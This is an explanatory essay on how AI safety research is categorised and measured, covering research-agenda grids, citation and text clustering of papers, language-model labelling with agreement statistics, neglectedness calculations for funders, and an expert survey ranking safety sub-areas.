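The 2025 *Shallow Review* labels agendas by approach and target case, using a grid devised by Richard Ngo. The grid has four approaches. Engineering improves a system by repeatedly adjusting its outputs, behavioural work studies how outputs depend on inputs, and cognitive work aims to understand the system's internal algorithms. The fourth approach, mathematics and philosophy, provides concepts for the other three.

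An agenda's target case is how hard alignment is in the situations where the agenda would help. In the average case, which Arb Research also calls "optimistic", models' written reasoning is faithful and dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. In the worst case, power-seeking is common and models can deceive people without having practised. The pessimistic case lies between these two. *Methodology* describes the labels as the reviewers' best guess.

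The table covers 38 of the roughly 70 agendas. An agenda with two approaches counts in both rows, but only once in the bottom row.

| Approach | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case | Mixed or varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Behavioural | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Cognitive | 2 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Mathematics or philosophy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| All 38 agendas | 10 | 10 | 14 | 4 |

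Nine of the 14 worst-case agendas take a cognitive approach, compared with two of the ten average-case ones. This makes sense, because if a model may be deceiving its developers, they can't rely on its outputs and have more reason to examine its internals.

The table doesn't show that most safety research is designed for the worst case, because its 38 agendas leave out iterative alignment. Iterative alignment rests on optimistic assumptions and, by Arb Research's estimates, has at least ten times as many staff as control, a worst-case agenda. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) lists the same assumptions for steering, which it labels average-case. These include the idea that alignment is a superficial feature of a model.

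Ngo's labels also differ from the formulas above in that "average" and "worst" describe the difficulty of the problem rather than the inputs to a system. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) gives the average case as the target for chatbot filters such as those in *Constitutional Classifiers*, yet the red-teamers' search for a universal jailbreak was a worst-case test over inputs. A filter built to withstand determined human attackers may be no help against a deceptive model.

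Researchers' goals can also differ from what they test. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that alignment research should try to bound the worst outcomes, whereas mainstream AI research improves average performance. In a July 2026 pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for worst-case or adversarial results and found them in four (40%, 95% confidence interval 17 to 69%). These were the sample's three papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation and its one paper on robustness. None of the four papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback or the two on interpretability had such results.

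Ten papers coded by one person are very weak evidence about a whole field. Part of the pattern was also inevitable, since a red-teaming paper is bound to report attacks. The pattern still contrasts usefully with the *Shallow Review*, which gives the worst case as the target for reverse-engineering models. That label describes what the work would achieve if it succeeded, and an early interpretability paper may make no safety claim that needs a worst-case test. More troublingly, Navaie also found that none of the ten papers cited an independent check of its central claim.

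### Problems with a score and problems without one

Safety problems also differ in whether researchers can measure their progress. In 2016 Christiano thought a developer could already write code that might lead to prosaic AGI, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment. Proposals for aligning such a system were at an earlier stage, because researchers needed good new ideas before they knew which experiments to run.

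This difference also affects surveys of the field. Arb Research tries to include such early-stage work, but admits that it mostly captures work on problems that someone can already write a paper about, so it probably under-represents problems without a clear measure of progress.

Average-case performance is also easier to measure than worst-case performance. Researchers can estimate average loss fairly well from a sample of ordinary inputs, but an attack gives only a lower bound on the largest loss, because a better attacker might find a worse input. A defence optimised against today's attacks could therefore score very well without much reducing the worst-case loss.

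### Logical induction and debate

*Logical Induction* is foundational, since its theory applies to any reasoner. Its standard of success is worst-case, because the limit on trading profits covers every permitted strategy, including the one best suited to exploiting the reasoner's probabilities. But the guarantee concerns the long run, and the probabilities can be badly wrong for any finite time before they improve, so it would be of limited use to someone facing a single high-stakes choice. The paper proves that the algorithm meets the standard, but there is no measure of whether meeting it would help make AI safe.

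*Prover-Estimator Debate* is theoretical but not foundational. Its main results are proofs, but its protocol is a way to reward AI systems during training, and it assumes that developers will train them much as they do now. Sorting papers by whether they contain proofs or experiments would group it with *Logical Induction*, which is foundational. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* does not divide theoretical from empirical work because many of its topics include both.

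Arb Research lists the worst case as the target for debate and labels the approach engineering and cognitive. The guarantee for an honest estimator combines the worst-case and average-case standards. It holds against any dishonest prover with comparable computing power, but ensures only that the estimator will not lose on average, so a dishonest prover could still win a particular debate. That may be acceptable when a developer uses thousands of debates to train a model and can correct occasional mistakes, but not when an irreversible decision depends on a single debate.

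## Classifying papers by citations, text clustering and language models

In the schemes described so far, people wrote the categories and then decided where each piece of research belonged, which takes a lot of reading. Arb Research's reviewers predict in *Methodology* that sorting the field by hand will one day stop making sense, even with help from language models. Other researchers have already automated part of this work by grouping papers that cite one another, grouping papers with similar wording, or having a language model read each abstract and choose a category.

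Researchers wanted something better than keyword counts, which can miss a topic that has no distinctive vocabulary, even if many people work on it. In an early count of safety papers in 2020, Juric and colleagues adjusted the search for each topic until about 90% of a sample of results was relevant. They found no search that worked well enough for verifiability, so they left the topic out of their charts.

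### Papers that cite one another

CSET maintains a map of the scientific literature in which an algorithm groups publications into clusters by their citation links. Toner and Acharya looked for safety research on this map in four steps:

1. They chose three areas (robustness, interpretability and reward learning) and listed keywords for each, such as "adversarial example" and "human feedback".
2. They selected the clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. This gave them 42 clusters.
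3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to concern a safety topic.
4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those 13, estimated how many papers were relevant, and dropped every cluster below 40%.

Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers: three for robustness (6,154 papers), two for interpretability (5,004) and three for reward learning (4,039).

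The algorithm formed the clusters, but Toner and Acharya derived the three areas from DeepMind's scheme of specification, robustness and assurance and from a list of research topics by Open Philanthropy. Their search could not have discovered a fourth area, and they say that the three are not exhaustive. They also used judgement in choosing keywords, leaving out "distributional shift", a central robustness problem, because researchers use the phrase in many other parts of machine learning.

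The clusters showed how well the chosen areas matched actual research. Robustness matched well, although one cluster of 4,406 papers was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. Reward learning matched badly because its clusters were mostly about robots that learn from people, and much of that work aimed to make robots respond better to individual users. Toner and Acharya concluded that reward learning may be an awkward fit for "AI safety". People listing topics by hand could easily have missed this, because they would already have thought of reward learning as safety research.

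Citations can also separate papers that belong together. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 list of accident problems, was in a cluster with popular books about the future of AI, such as Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Fewer than half of the papers in that cluster were about AI, so the cluster failed the second step, and Toner and Acharya described it only in an appendix. Their main results therefore leave out one of the field's best-known technical agendas. People who write about the distant future also cite that agenda, and a citation link does not record why one author cited another.

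The numbers are not fully reliable. The main text estimates that 81% of the 1,352 papers in one reward-learning cluster are relevant, but the appendix gives 56%, a difference of about 340 papers. The clusters also change. CSET updated the map before the study was published, and none of the eight clusters remained in its original form, so Toner and Acharya could only point readers to the most similar new ones.

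### Papers with similar text

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) grouped papers by their text in *Researching Alignment Research*. They collected preprints and posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work. A language model called SPECTER turned each title and abstract into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. SPECTER's developers trained it to give similar vectors to papers that cite each other, so this method also depends partly on citations.

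The researchers then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Someone first chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the vectors, assigns each paper to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its papers, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It tries to make this total small:

J = sum over all papers of (distance from the paper to the centre of its cluster)²

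J cannot be used on its own to choose k. More clusters almost always make it smaller, and it reaches zero when every paper has a cluster to itself. The elbow method looks for the point after which extra clusters bring little improvement. For example, suppose J is 100 for one cluster and then 70, 50, 37, 28, 26 and 25 for two to seven. The fifth cluster lowers J by 9 and the sixth by only 2, so the curve bends at five. Real curves often bend more gradually, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the number of clusters is partly subjective. They also chose five:

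- **Agent alignment** deals with AI systems that act in an environment, typically after reinforcement learning.
- **Alignment foundations** is about the basic concepts that alignment research needs.
- **Tool alignment** deals with systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- **AI governance** covers the politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI.
- **Value alignment** is about learning what people prefer and keeping AI systems from acting against it.

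The algorithm produced five unnamed clusters of papers. Kirchner and colleagues named them after skimming the papers and looking at who had written the most in each cluster. The names don't follow a single principle of division. "Agent" and "tool" are kinds of AI system, governance is a kind of solution, and value alignment is an aim. Every hand-made scheme has at least an intended principle, but k-means groups papers only by distance, so people have to work out afterwards what the papers in a cluster have in common. This may be little more than wording, and Kirchner and colleagues accept that similar text need not mean a shared agenda.

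*Logical Induction* would fit easily under alignment foundations. That cluster held most of the field's early influential work, and relatively few people wrote most of it. The cluster was also largely disconnected from agent and tool alignment, which could mean that theorists and experimenters seldom build on each other's results.

The researchers acknowledge that forum posts and preprints have different formats, which bias the vectors. Most of the foundations cluster consisted of forum posts, so its isolation may also partly reflect how people write on the forum. The researchers list as further biases that people may keep some important topics out of print because publishing would be dangerous, and that counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about.

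Kirchner and colleagues clustered the papers using all 768 numbers and drew the two-dimensional map only for display. One reader had worried that they clustered on the map itself, which would have thrown away most of the information. Another reader objected that the clusters depend on which papers are in the collection. This objection is stronger, because the original collection had missed many recent preprints. Kirchner and colleagues found the missing ones with a trained classifier and redrew the map, and the five clusters still occupied separate regions. But they did not run k-means again on the larger collection, and conceded that the clusters might look slightly different if they did. The added papers also filled some of the gap between foundations and agent alignment, so the foundations cluster may have looked isolated partly because papers were missing.

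Some clustering algorithms do not need a value for k. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of 692 papers on bias in AI, used HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups and can leave outliers unassigned. It found four clusters and left eight papers unassigned. The researchers' manual scheme had five domains. HDBSCAN still needs a minimum cluster size, which the researchers set to 20 papers, so a topic with 15 papers could not form a cluster, however distinct it was.

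Even a good text model may not reproduce the categories that experts use. *A Semantic Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026) clustered general academic papers with a newer version of SPECTER and compared the clusters with an international classification of research fields. It measured the match by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if a paper's cluster gives no information about its field and 1 if the two groupings match perfectly. The model scored 0.195, which is clearly better than the 0.123 for a method based on word frequencies but still a weak match. The clusters and the experts' fields may reflect different similarities between papers, so the result doesn't show that the fields are right and the clusters wrong.

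### Words that appear together

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, clustered words instead of papers. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and screened the results down to 383 papers. A program called VOSviewer then linked terms that occurred in the same title or abstract, ignoring terms with fewer than ten occurrences. The terms formed four clusters:

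- the motives for safety research, including health, trust and accountability
- safe reinforcement learning
- supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples
- adversarial attacks and defences

Only reinforcement learning and agent alignment clearly overlap with the five clusters of Kirchner and colleagues. No cluster covers foundations or language models. The difference in sources probably explains more of this than the difference in algorithms. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out forum posts, where most of the foundations work had appeared, and searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Searching for "robust" brings in many ordinary machine learning papers, such as those on classifiers that cope with mislabelled data.

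They also sorted the papers by hand into eight types of risk, building on DeepMind's categories, and the largest type was noise and outliers. They conclude that AI safety naturally extends older kinds of safety engineering. This fairly describes their 383 papers, but it is weak evidence about the whole field because their search favoured engineering terms.

The 2025 *Shallow Review* found automatic clustering unimpressive. Its reviewers also asked an AI to revise their categories to fit the papers they had collected, but they report in *Methodology* that this did not work well either, and they went back to splitting and merging agendas by hand. They give no examples or scores, so readers cannot tell whether the clusters were incoherent or just different from what the reviewers expected. They mention more specialised clustering methods as an option for later editions.

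### Two counts by language model

A language model can apply written definitions to far more abstracts than a team of people could read. A conference tracker from 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 until the summer of 2026. A DeepSeek model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) under safety and sorted them into 17 subdomains.

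*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covered 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: the same three conferences, a general AI conference, three on language processing and three on ethics. Silva and Oduro first used a newer DeepSeek model to sort the papers into four similar classes, with instructions to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, and kept 3,172 possible safety papers. They then used a longer prompt to assess how central the safety concern was to each of these. They dropped the papers where it was only a side note and confirmed 2,182, in 19 subdomains and seven groups.

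They wanted to find out whether safety research addresses racism against Black people. They chose a narrow definition of safety, close to the one in AI companies' safety frameworks, which covers work to understand, align or protect very capable AI in order to prevent misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Under this definition, most work on social bias in language models counts as ethics. They point out that a finding that safety research neglects race would therefore be partly true by definition, so they also recorded how each abstract described the harm, regardless of the paper's class. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

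The table compares the main subdomains and some of the smallest.

| Subdomain | Conference tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
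| Agent foundations | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Model organisms | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Silva and Oduro's 19 subdomains are the tracker's 17 plus one for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness and one for auditing, so the two studies did not arrive at these headings independently. Neither study has a subdomain for unlearning. Silva and Oduro have a group called "Capability Control & Unlearning", but its only subdomain is alignment training, so a paper such as *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* would probably be hard to find in a category of 398 papers.

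The studies agree closely on growth. In the tracker, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.7% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023 and 6.1% in 2025. Silva and Oduro found 0.5%, 1.5% and 6.4% for the same years. However, similar totals can include different kinds of papers. Toner and Acharya estimated that safety was less than 1% of AI research, which is close to the other studies' early figures, but many of their papers were about fooling image classifiers or teaching robots, work that Silva and Oduro's definition mostly excludes.

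### Why the two counts differ

The studies disagree about which area was largest in 2020. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva and Oduro report that 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 were already attempts to understand models, a group that consists almost entirely of interpretability.

Definitions probably account for much of this. Silva and Oduro count adversarial robustness as safety only for language models and agents, and classify the robustness of narrow image models as reliability. Most early research on adversarial attacks concerned image models, so this rule excludes much of what might have been the largest category in 2020. They are more inclusive with interpretability, counting as safety any general insight into how models represent information or reason, even if it comes from a toy model.

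Adversarial robustness and red-teaming both involve attacks on AI systems, and together they make up 25% of safety papers in each study. This match suggests that part of the gap between 13% and 6% comes from how each study divided papers between the two labels, though it may be a coincidence because the studies cover different years.

The two studies overlap substantially in the conferences they cover. The three shared conferences supplied 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers, and for 2020 both studies include the same number of papers from them (3,669). The ethics conferences hardly affect the result, since they published only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers. The language conferences could have a larger effect, because people who study language models are more likely to publish attacks on chatbots there, which would raise the share of red-teaming papers.

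The years covered strongly affect the overall shares. The tracker includes papers from 2026, which make up 999 of its 2,328 safety papers (43%), while Silva and Oduro stopped at 2025. Any change in what researchers worked on in 2026 therefore affects only the tracker's column of the table.

The early percentages also rest on very few papers. The tracker has 26 safety papers for 2020, and Silva and Oduro have 34. Their 55.9% is 19 of those 34, so reclassifying one paper changes the share by about three percentage points. Silva and Oduro mark years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. The two accounts also cover different periods, three years for the tracker and one for Silva and Oduro, so both could be right.

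Small numbers matter most for agent foundations, the theoretical programme behind *Logical Induction*. Silva and Oduro report that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and write that it "almost disappeared". Those percentages represent 6 of 34 papers in 2020 and about 8 of 1,282 in 2025. If the 34 papers were a random sample of a larger body of research, the true share in 2020 could plausibly have been anywhere from 8% to 34%. The share certainly fell, but it fell because safety research at these conferences grew nearly 40-fold while the number of agent foundations papers stayed about the same. The counts also leave out forum posts, preprints and workshop papers, so they cannot show whether the programme itself shrank.

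### The same papers under two definitions

The effect of definitions is easier to see when two studies label the same papers. Roytburg and Miller had earlier sorted papers into safety and ethics to study who collaborates with whom. Of 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, they kept the 11,831 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords caught 91% of safety papers but also 41% of papers that were not about safety, as might be expected from a list that includes words as common as "testing" and "validation". They therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, judge whether each paper's main topic was safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

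Their prompt described safety as work to make advanced AI systems "robust, reliable, and behave as intended". Silva and Oduro trace this to the broad definition in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They found 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own collection and compared the labels with those from their first stage:

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
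|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 10% | 27% | 31% | 32% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18% | 19% | 45% | 18% |

Only about 514 of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety research kept that label under the narrower definition. Both labels were applied to the same papers, so differences in conference or year cannot explain the drop. Most of the ethics labels stayed the same, which suggests that the two studies' definitions of ethics research are much closer than their definitions of safety research.

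Safety and reliability together, which match the broad definition, account for only 58% of the 1,882 papers. Another third were classified as general machine learning. Silva and Oduro say that these papers use the language of safety in a different sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, which avoids options with little data. If they are right, many of these papers would not count as safety under a careful reading of either definition, and Roytburg and Miller's filter included too many papers. The studies also used different language models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt. Roytburg and Miller had cautioned that another taxonomy could change their results.

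### Agreement between labellers

To check a classification, researchers often have two people or two models label the same papers. The simplest measure is the share of papers on which they agree. It can be misleading when one label is very common, because two labellers who chose at random would then agree often too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

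Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Silva and Oduro repeated both stages on samples of papers with Gemma, a model from a different family. To decide whether a paper stayed in the study, the models judged whether its safety or ethics concern was more than a side note. The two models agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46, which means their agreement was a little under half of the way from chance to perfect. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 72%, since (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46. The original model had answered yes for 77% of papers. If Gemma answered yes for about 91%, both would answer yes by chance for 0.77 × 0.91 ≈ 70% of papers and no for 0.23 × 0.09 ≈ 2%, which gives the 72%.

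The models also agreed 85% of the time on whether an abstract mentions harm to people, but here kappa was higher, at 0.70. Yes and no answers were more evenly split on this question, so the models would have agreed only about 50% of the time by chance.

Kappa can understate agreement when one label dominates. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.79 for the side-note question. Neither measure shows which model is right. One of the researchers read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed about this question and agreed with the original model on 29, but for 30 disagreements in the first stage, the same person agreed with Gemma on 18. This check covers only papers where the models gave different answers, so it would miss any mistake they shared.

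The models also agreed on a paper's group 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. Chance agreement was low because there were so many groups. Identifying a paper's type of research was therefore easier than deciding whether to count it, so the total of 2,182 is less certain than the division into groups.

Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between two people who checked the filter's decisions on 120 papers. The two agreed on 111 of the papers, which is exactly 0.925, so the reported figure is probably raw agreement. If yes and no answers were equally common, the kappa would be 0.85, which is still high.

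*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers on how far they engage with safety and ethics and how far they integrate the two. The two researchers also scored 272 of the papers themselves. Their initial agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own score if convinced, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of these changes probably corrected real mistakes, but the revised scores were no longer independent of the model's, so the initial kappa values better indicate how hard the task was.

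High agreement is also weak evidence that a definition is good. With the same instructions, Silva and Oduro's two models agreed on 98% of first-stage decisions about whether to keep a paper (κ = 0.89). With different instructions, only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers stayed in the safety class. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because most of the 69,290 papers are obviously not about safety or ethics, but the choice of definition appears to matter far more than the choice of model.

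### Whether data can replace human choice

All of these methods depend on human choices. A language model that labels abstracts applies a definition someone chose, so that choice is visible. The choices in clustering are harder to see, because decisions about what to collect and how small a cluster may be look like technical settings. Kirchner and colleagues were right to claim only that their method was "comparatively" unbiased, because people had chosen the collection, the text model and the number of clusters before the algorithm produced a result.

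Automatic methods still have two advantages. Their results can contradict what the researchers expected, as when the papers on reward learning turned out to be mostly about robots. Other people can also rerun the analysis with different choices. Silva and Oduro plan to release their labels, so a critic who thinks their definition is too narrow could merge two classes and recount the papers in an afternoon. Doing the same with a hand-sorted list would mean reading hundreds of papers again.

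The data cannot show which categories are worth having. The tracker's creators wanted to score each paper by its relevance to existential risk, which might have mattered more to a funder than the paper's topic. They left the score out because language models judged relevance poorly and even people sometimes disagreed with one another.

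## How category size makes research look neglected

Agent foundations accounts for 1 to 2% of the safety papers in both conference counts, and control accounts for less than half a percent. Any category is small if it is defined narrowly enough, so these low shares may reflect how the categories were drawn as much as how little research exists. A funder looking for gaps might therefore mistake a narrow category for a neglected one.

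### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives. Funders often combine it with importance (how much good it would do to solve the problem) and tractability (how far extra work would go towards solving it). Open Philanthropy created this framework, and a careers-advice organisation helped to develop the quantitative version. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the three factors as ratios:

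- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

The percentages cancel when the three are multiplied:

importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done / extra dollar

The third factor depends only on the resources a problem already receives. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a problem that gets $10 million a year, but only a 0.1% increase for one that gets $1 billion. The same calculation works with years of work instead of dollars.

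The framework favours neglected problems because people usually take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. 80,000 Hours adds that neglectedness is a good sign only if others are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. They may have a good reason, such as that nobody knows how to make progress on it.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that problems differ less in tractability than people tend to think. If that is right, scale and neglectedness will often decide a ranking, and both depend on where someone draws the problem's boundaries.

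### Splitting an area into parts

Let S be the importance of an area, R its yearly resources, and T the fraction of the problem that doubling those resources would solve. For a small addition:

good done per extra dollar = S × T / R

Now split the area into k equal parts. Each part receives R/k, so it looks k times more neglected than the whole. Doubling the resources of one part still solves a fraction T of that part. If solving the part is worth S/k, then:

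(S/k) × T / (R/k) = S × T / R

The result is the same as before, which is correct because relabelling the research moved no money. But if someone assigns each part the importance of the whole area, the result is k × S × T / R, which is k times too high.

Suppose an area receives $20 million a year, a complete solution is worth 1,000 units of good, and doubling the resources would solve 10% of the problem. Someone then splits the area into five parts.

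| What the funder considers | Importance | Yearly resources | Good done per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole area | 1,000 | $20 million | 5 |
| One part, with a fifth of the importance | 200 | $4 million | 5 |
| One part, with the importance of the whole | 1,000 | $4 million | 25 |

80,000 Hours uses a points system in which two points stand for a factor of ten. An area that receives $100 million a year scores 6 for neglectedness. If it were split into ten equal parts, each part would score 8, and its importance score should therefore be two points lower than the whole area's. 80,000 Hours warns readers to assess both factors together, using the same definition of the problem, and notes that a motivated person could make a problem look more pressing by redefining it.

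The mistake is easy to make in AI safety because arguments about importance usually concern a whole danger, while staff counts concern one method. Someone might compare Arb Research's low staff estimate for unlearning with the full harm of an AI-assisted biological attack and conclude that unlearning is extremely neglected. But people working on data filtering, chatbot filters and DNA order screening are trying to prevent the same attack, and the same comparison would make each of those defences look neglected too.

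Dividing importance equally also assumes that the values of the parts add up, which they may not. If either data filtering or unlearning would be enough to make a model safe to release, solving both is worth no more than solving one. If safety requires both a good training objective and a system that learns the intended goal from it, solving only one may achieve very little. A funder has to estimate what a part is worth given what the other parts are likely to achieve, so S/k is only a crude starting point.

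Michael Dickens explicitly uses the inverse relation in a review of neglected AI projects that the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned. Dickens supposes a 20% chance that AI aligned with humans would still be bad for animals, and observes that work on this problem receives much less than 20% as much funding as AI safety. If cost-effectiveness is inversely proportional to investment, the animal work is the better use of an extra dollar. Dickens rightly scales down importance as well as resources for the narrower problem, but the choice of comparison is more doubtful. Dickens puts the animal work at under 5% of AI safety resources, but if the roughly 70 agendas in the *Shallow Review* shared the field's money equally, each would get about 1.4%. Almost any single agenda looks underfunded next to the whole field. *Everything is neglected* suggests avoiding this problem by comparing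 an area with a donor's realistic alternatives.

### Crowded areas with empty corners

Categories can also be too broad. Suppose the five topics in the $20 million area receive $11 million, $6 million, $2 million, $1 million and nothing. A funder who sees only the total may decide that the area has enough money and never learn that one topic has none. Google DeepMind's division of cyberattacks into phases revealed a similar gap.

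Linsefors and Amber Dawn (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, argue that people who prioritise whole problems will miss good solutions within crowded problems. They acknowledge that solutions are harder to list than problems because there are more of them, and they ask what to do about solutions nobody has thought of yet.

The formula also fails for a topic with no resources, because dividing by zero makes the value of the first dollar infinite. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise. This assumption is sensible, since obscure topics often turn out to have somebody working on them.

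A single rating for a broad research area can hide neglected work within it unless the accompanying text names that work. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a 2022 post that Hendrycks co-wrote, rates 12 research areas from one to three dots for neglectedness. Adversarial robustness gets one dot because many researchers work on it. The post also names neglected parts of the area, including the robustness of very large systems, which academics rarely have the computing power to study, and attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance.

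### How lists affect judgement

Psychologists have found that people's estimates depend on how a list divides the possibilities. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that breaking a description into its components makes the event seem more probable. In one experiment, participants estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes. Estimates for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%) added up to 73%, although together these categories cover the same deaths.

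Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found a related bias, called partition dependence, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). When people assign probabilities to a list of events, they lean towards giving each event the same probability. Fox and Clemen think people typically start from equal probabilities and adjust too little. The wording of a question can change the starting point. "Will Sunday be the hottest day next week?" suggests two possibilities and a starting point of 1/2 for Sunday, while "Which day will be the hottest?" suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of 1/7. Across four studies of paired questions like these, people's answers leaned towards the starting point that the wording suggested.

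If experts judge AI risks in the same way, the list they receive will influence their answers. Equal shares would give "misuse" and "misalignment" 50% each. If the survey's designers split misuse into cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and manipulation, equal shares across the five categories would give misuse a combined 80%.

Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) showed in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* that people spread money in a similar way. Their experiments included dividing money among beneficiaries. If a donor splits money evenly among one international charity and four local ones, the international charity gets 20%. If the donor instead splits it evenly between "international" and "local", that charity gets 50%. The effect was weaker among people with more experience of telling the options apart and among those with stronger preferences. Specialist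 funders are therefore probably less susceptible than newcomers, though this is a guess, because the experiments did not examine them separately.

Open Philanthropy's call for proposals shows how much money could depend on this. Splitting the planned $40 million evenly over the 21 research directions would give model transparency, which has seven of them, about $13.3 million, while splitting it evenly over the five clusters would give model transparency $8 million. Open Philanthropy was choosing among applications and had no reason to do either, but a donor who had only the list might well do one or the other.

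### Fifty-three experts and 105 sub-areas

The most detailed attempt to rank technical safety research by expert opinion is a survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided the field into 20 categories and 105 sub-areas. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part, each rating sub-areas in categories that matched their expertise. Participants stated how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two claims:

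- **Importance:** solving the sub-area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The "promise" of a sub-area is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. The table gives some of the results, with the number of ratings in brackets.

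| Rank | Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 4 | Monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
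| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |
| 67 | Targeted changes to model behaviour, including unlearning | 3.00 (4) | 3.00 (5) | 9.00 |

Very few experts rated the top-ranked sub-areas. If one of the three who rated the importance of the top sub-area had chosen 4 instead of 5, it would have come third. A 3 from that expert would have put it sixth. The three lowest-ranked sub-areas also have only three ratings per question. This is expected when a small sample is finely divided, because averages of three or four ratings vary more than averages of ten or fifteen and so tend to fill both ends of a ranking. The survey collected 546 assessments, about five per sub-area. With half as many sub-areas, each would have had about ten.

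O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 sub-areas because they had two or fewer ratings on either question. The ranking covers the remaining 76 and omits every sub-area in fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. This omission is not evidence that experts consider those subjects unimportant. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional, and suggest that the many machine-learning academics in the sample may have favoured topics popular in their own field.

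The division into sub-areas also affects the survey's main conclusion, that experts favour practical evaluation over theory. Six of the top ten entries concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities. If the survey had combined the entries for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception, they would fill one place instead of three. The Google DeepMind study of cyberattacks fits both "cyber evaluations" and "quantifying cyber threats", so one line of research occupies two places in the top ten. Unlearning, by contrast, shares an entry with every other targeted change to a model's behaviour, so an expert who thought highly of unlearning alone could not record that.

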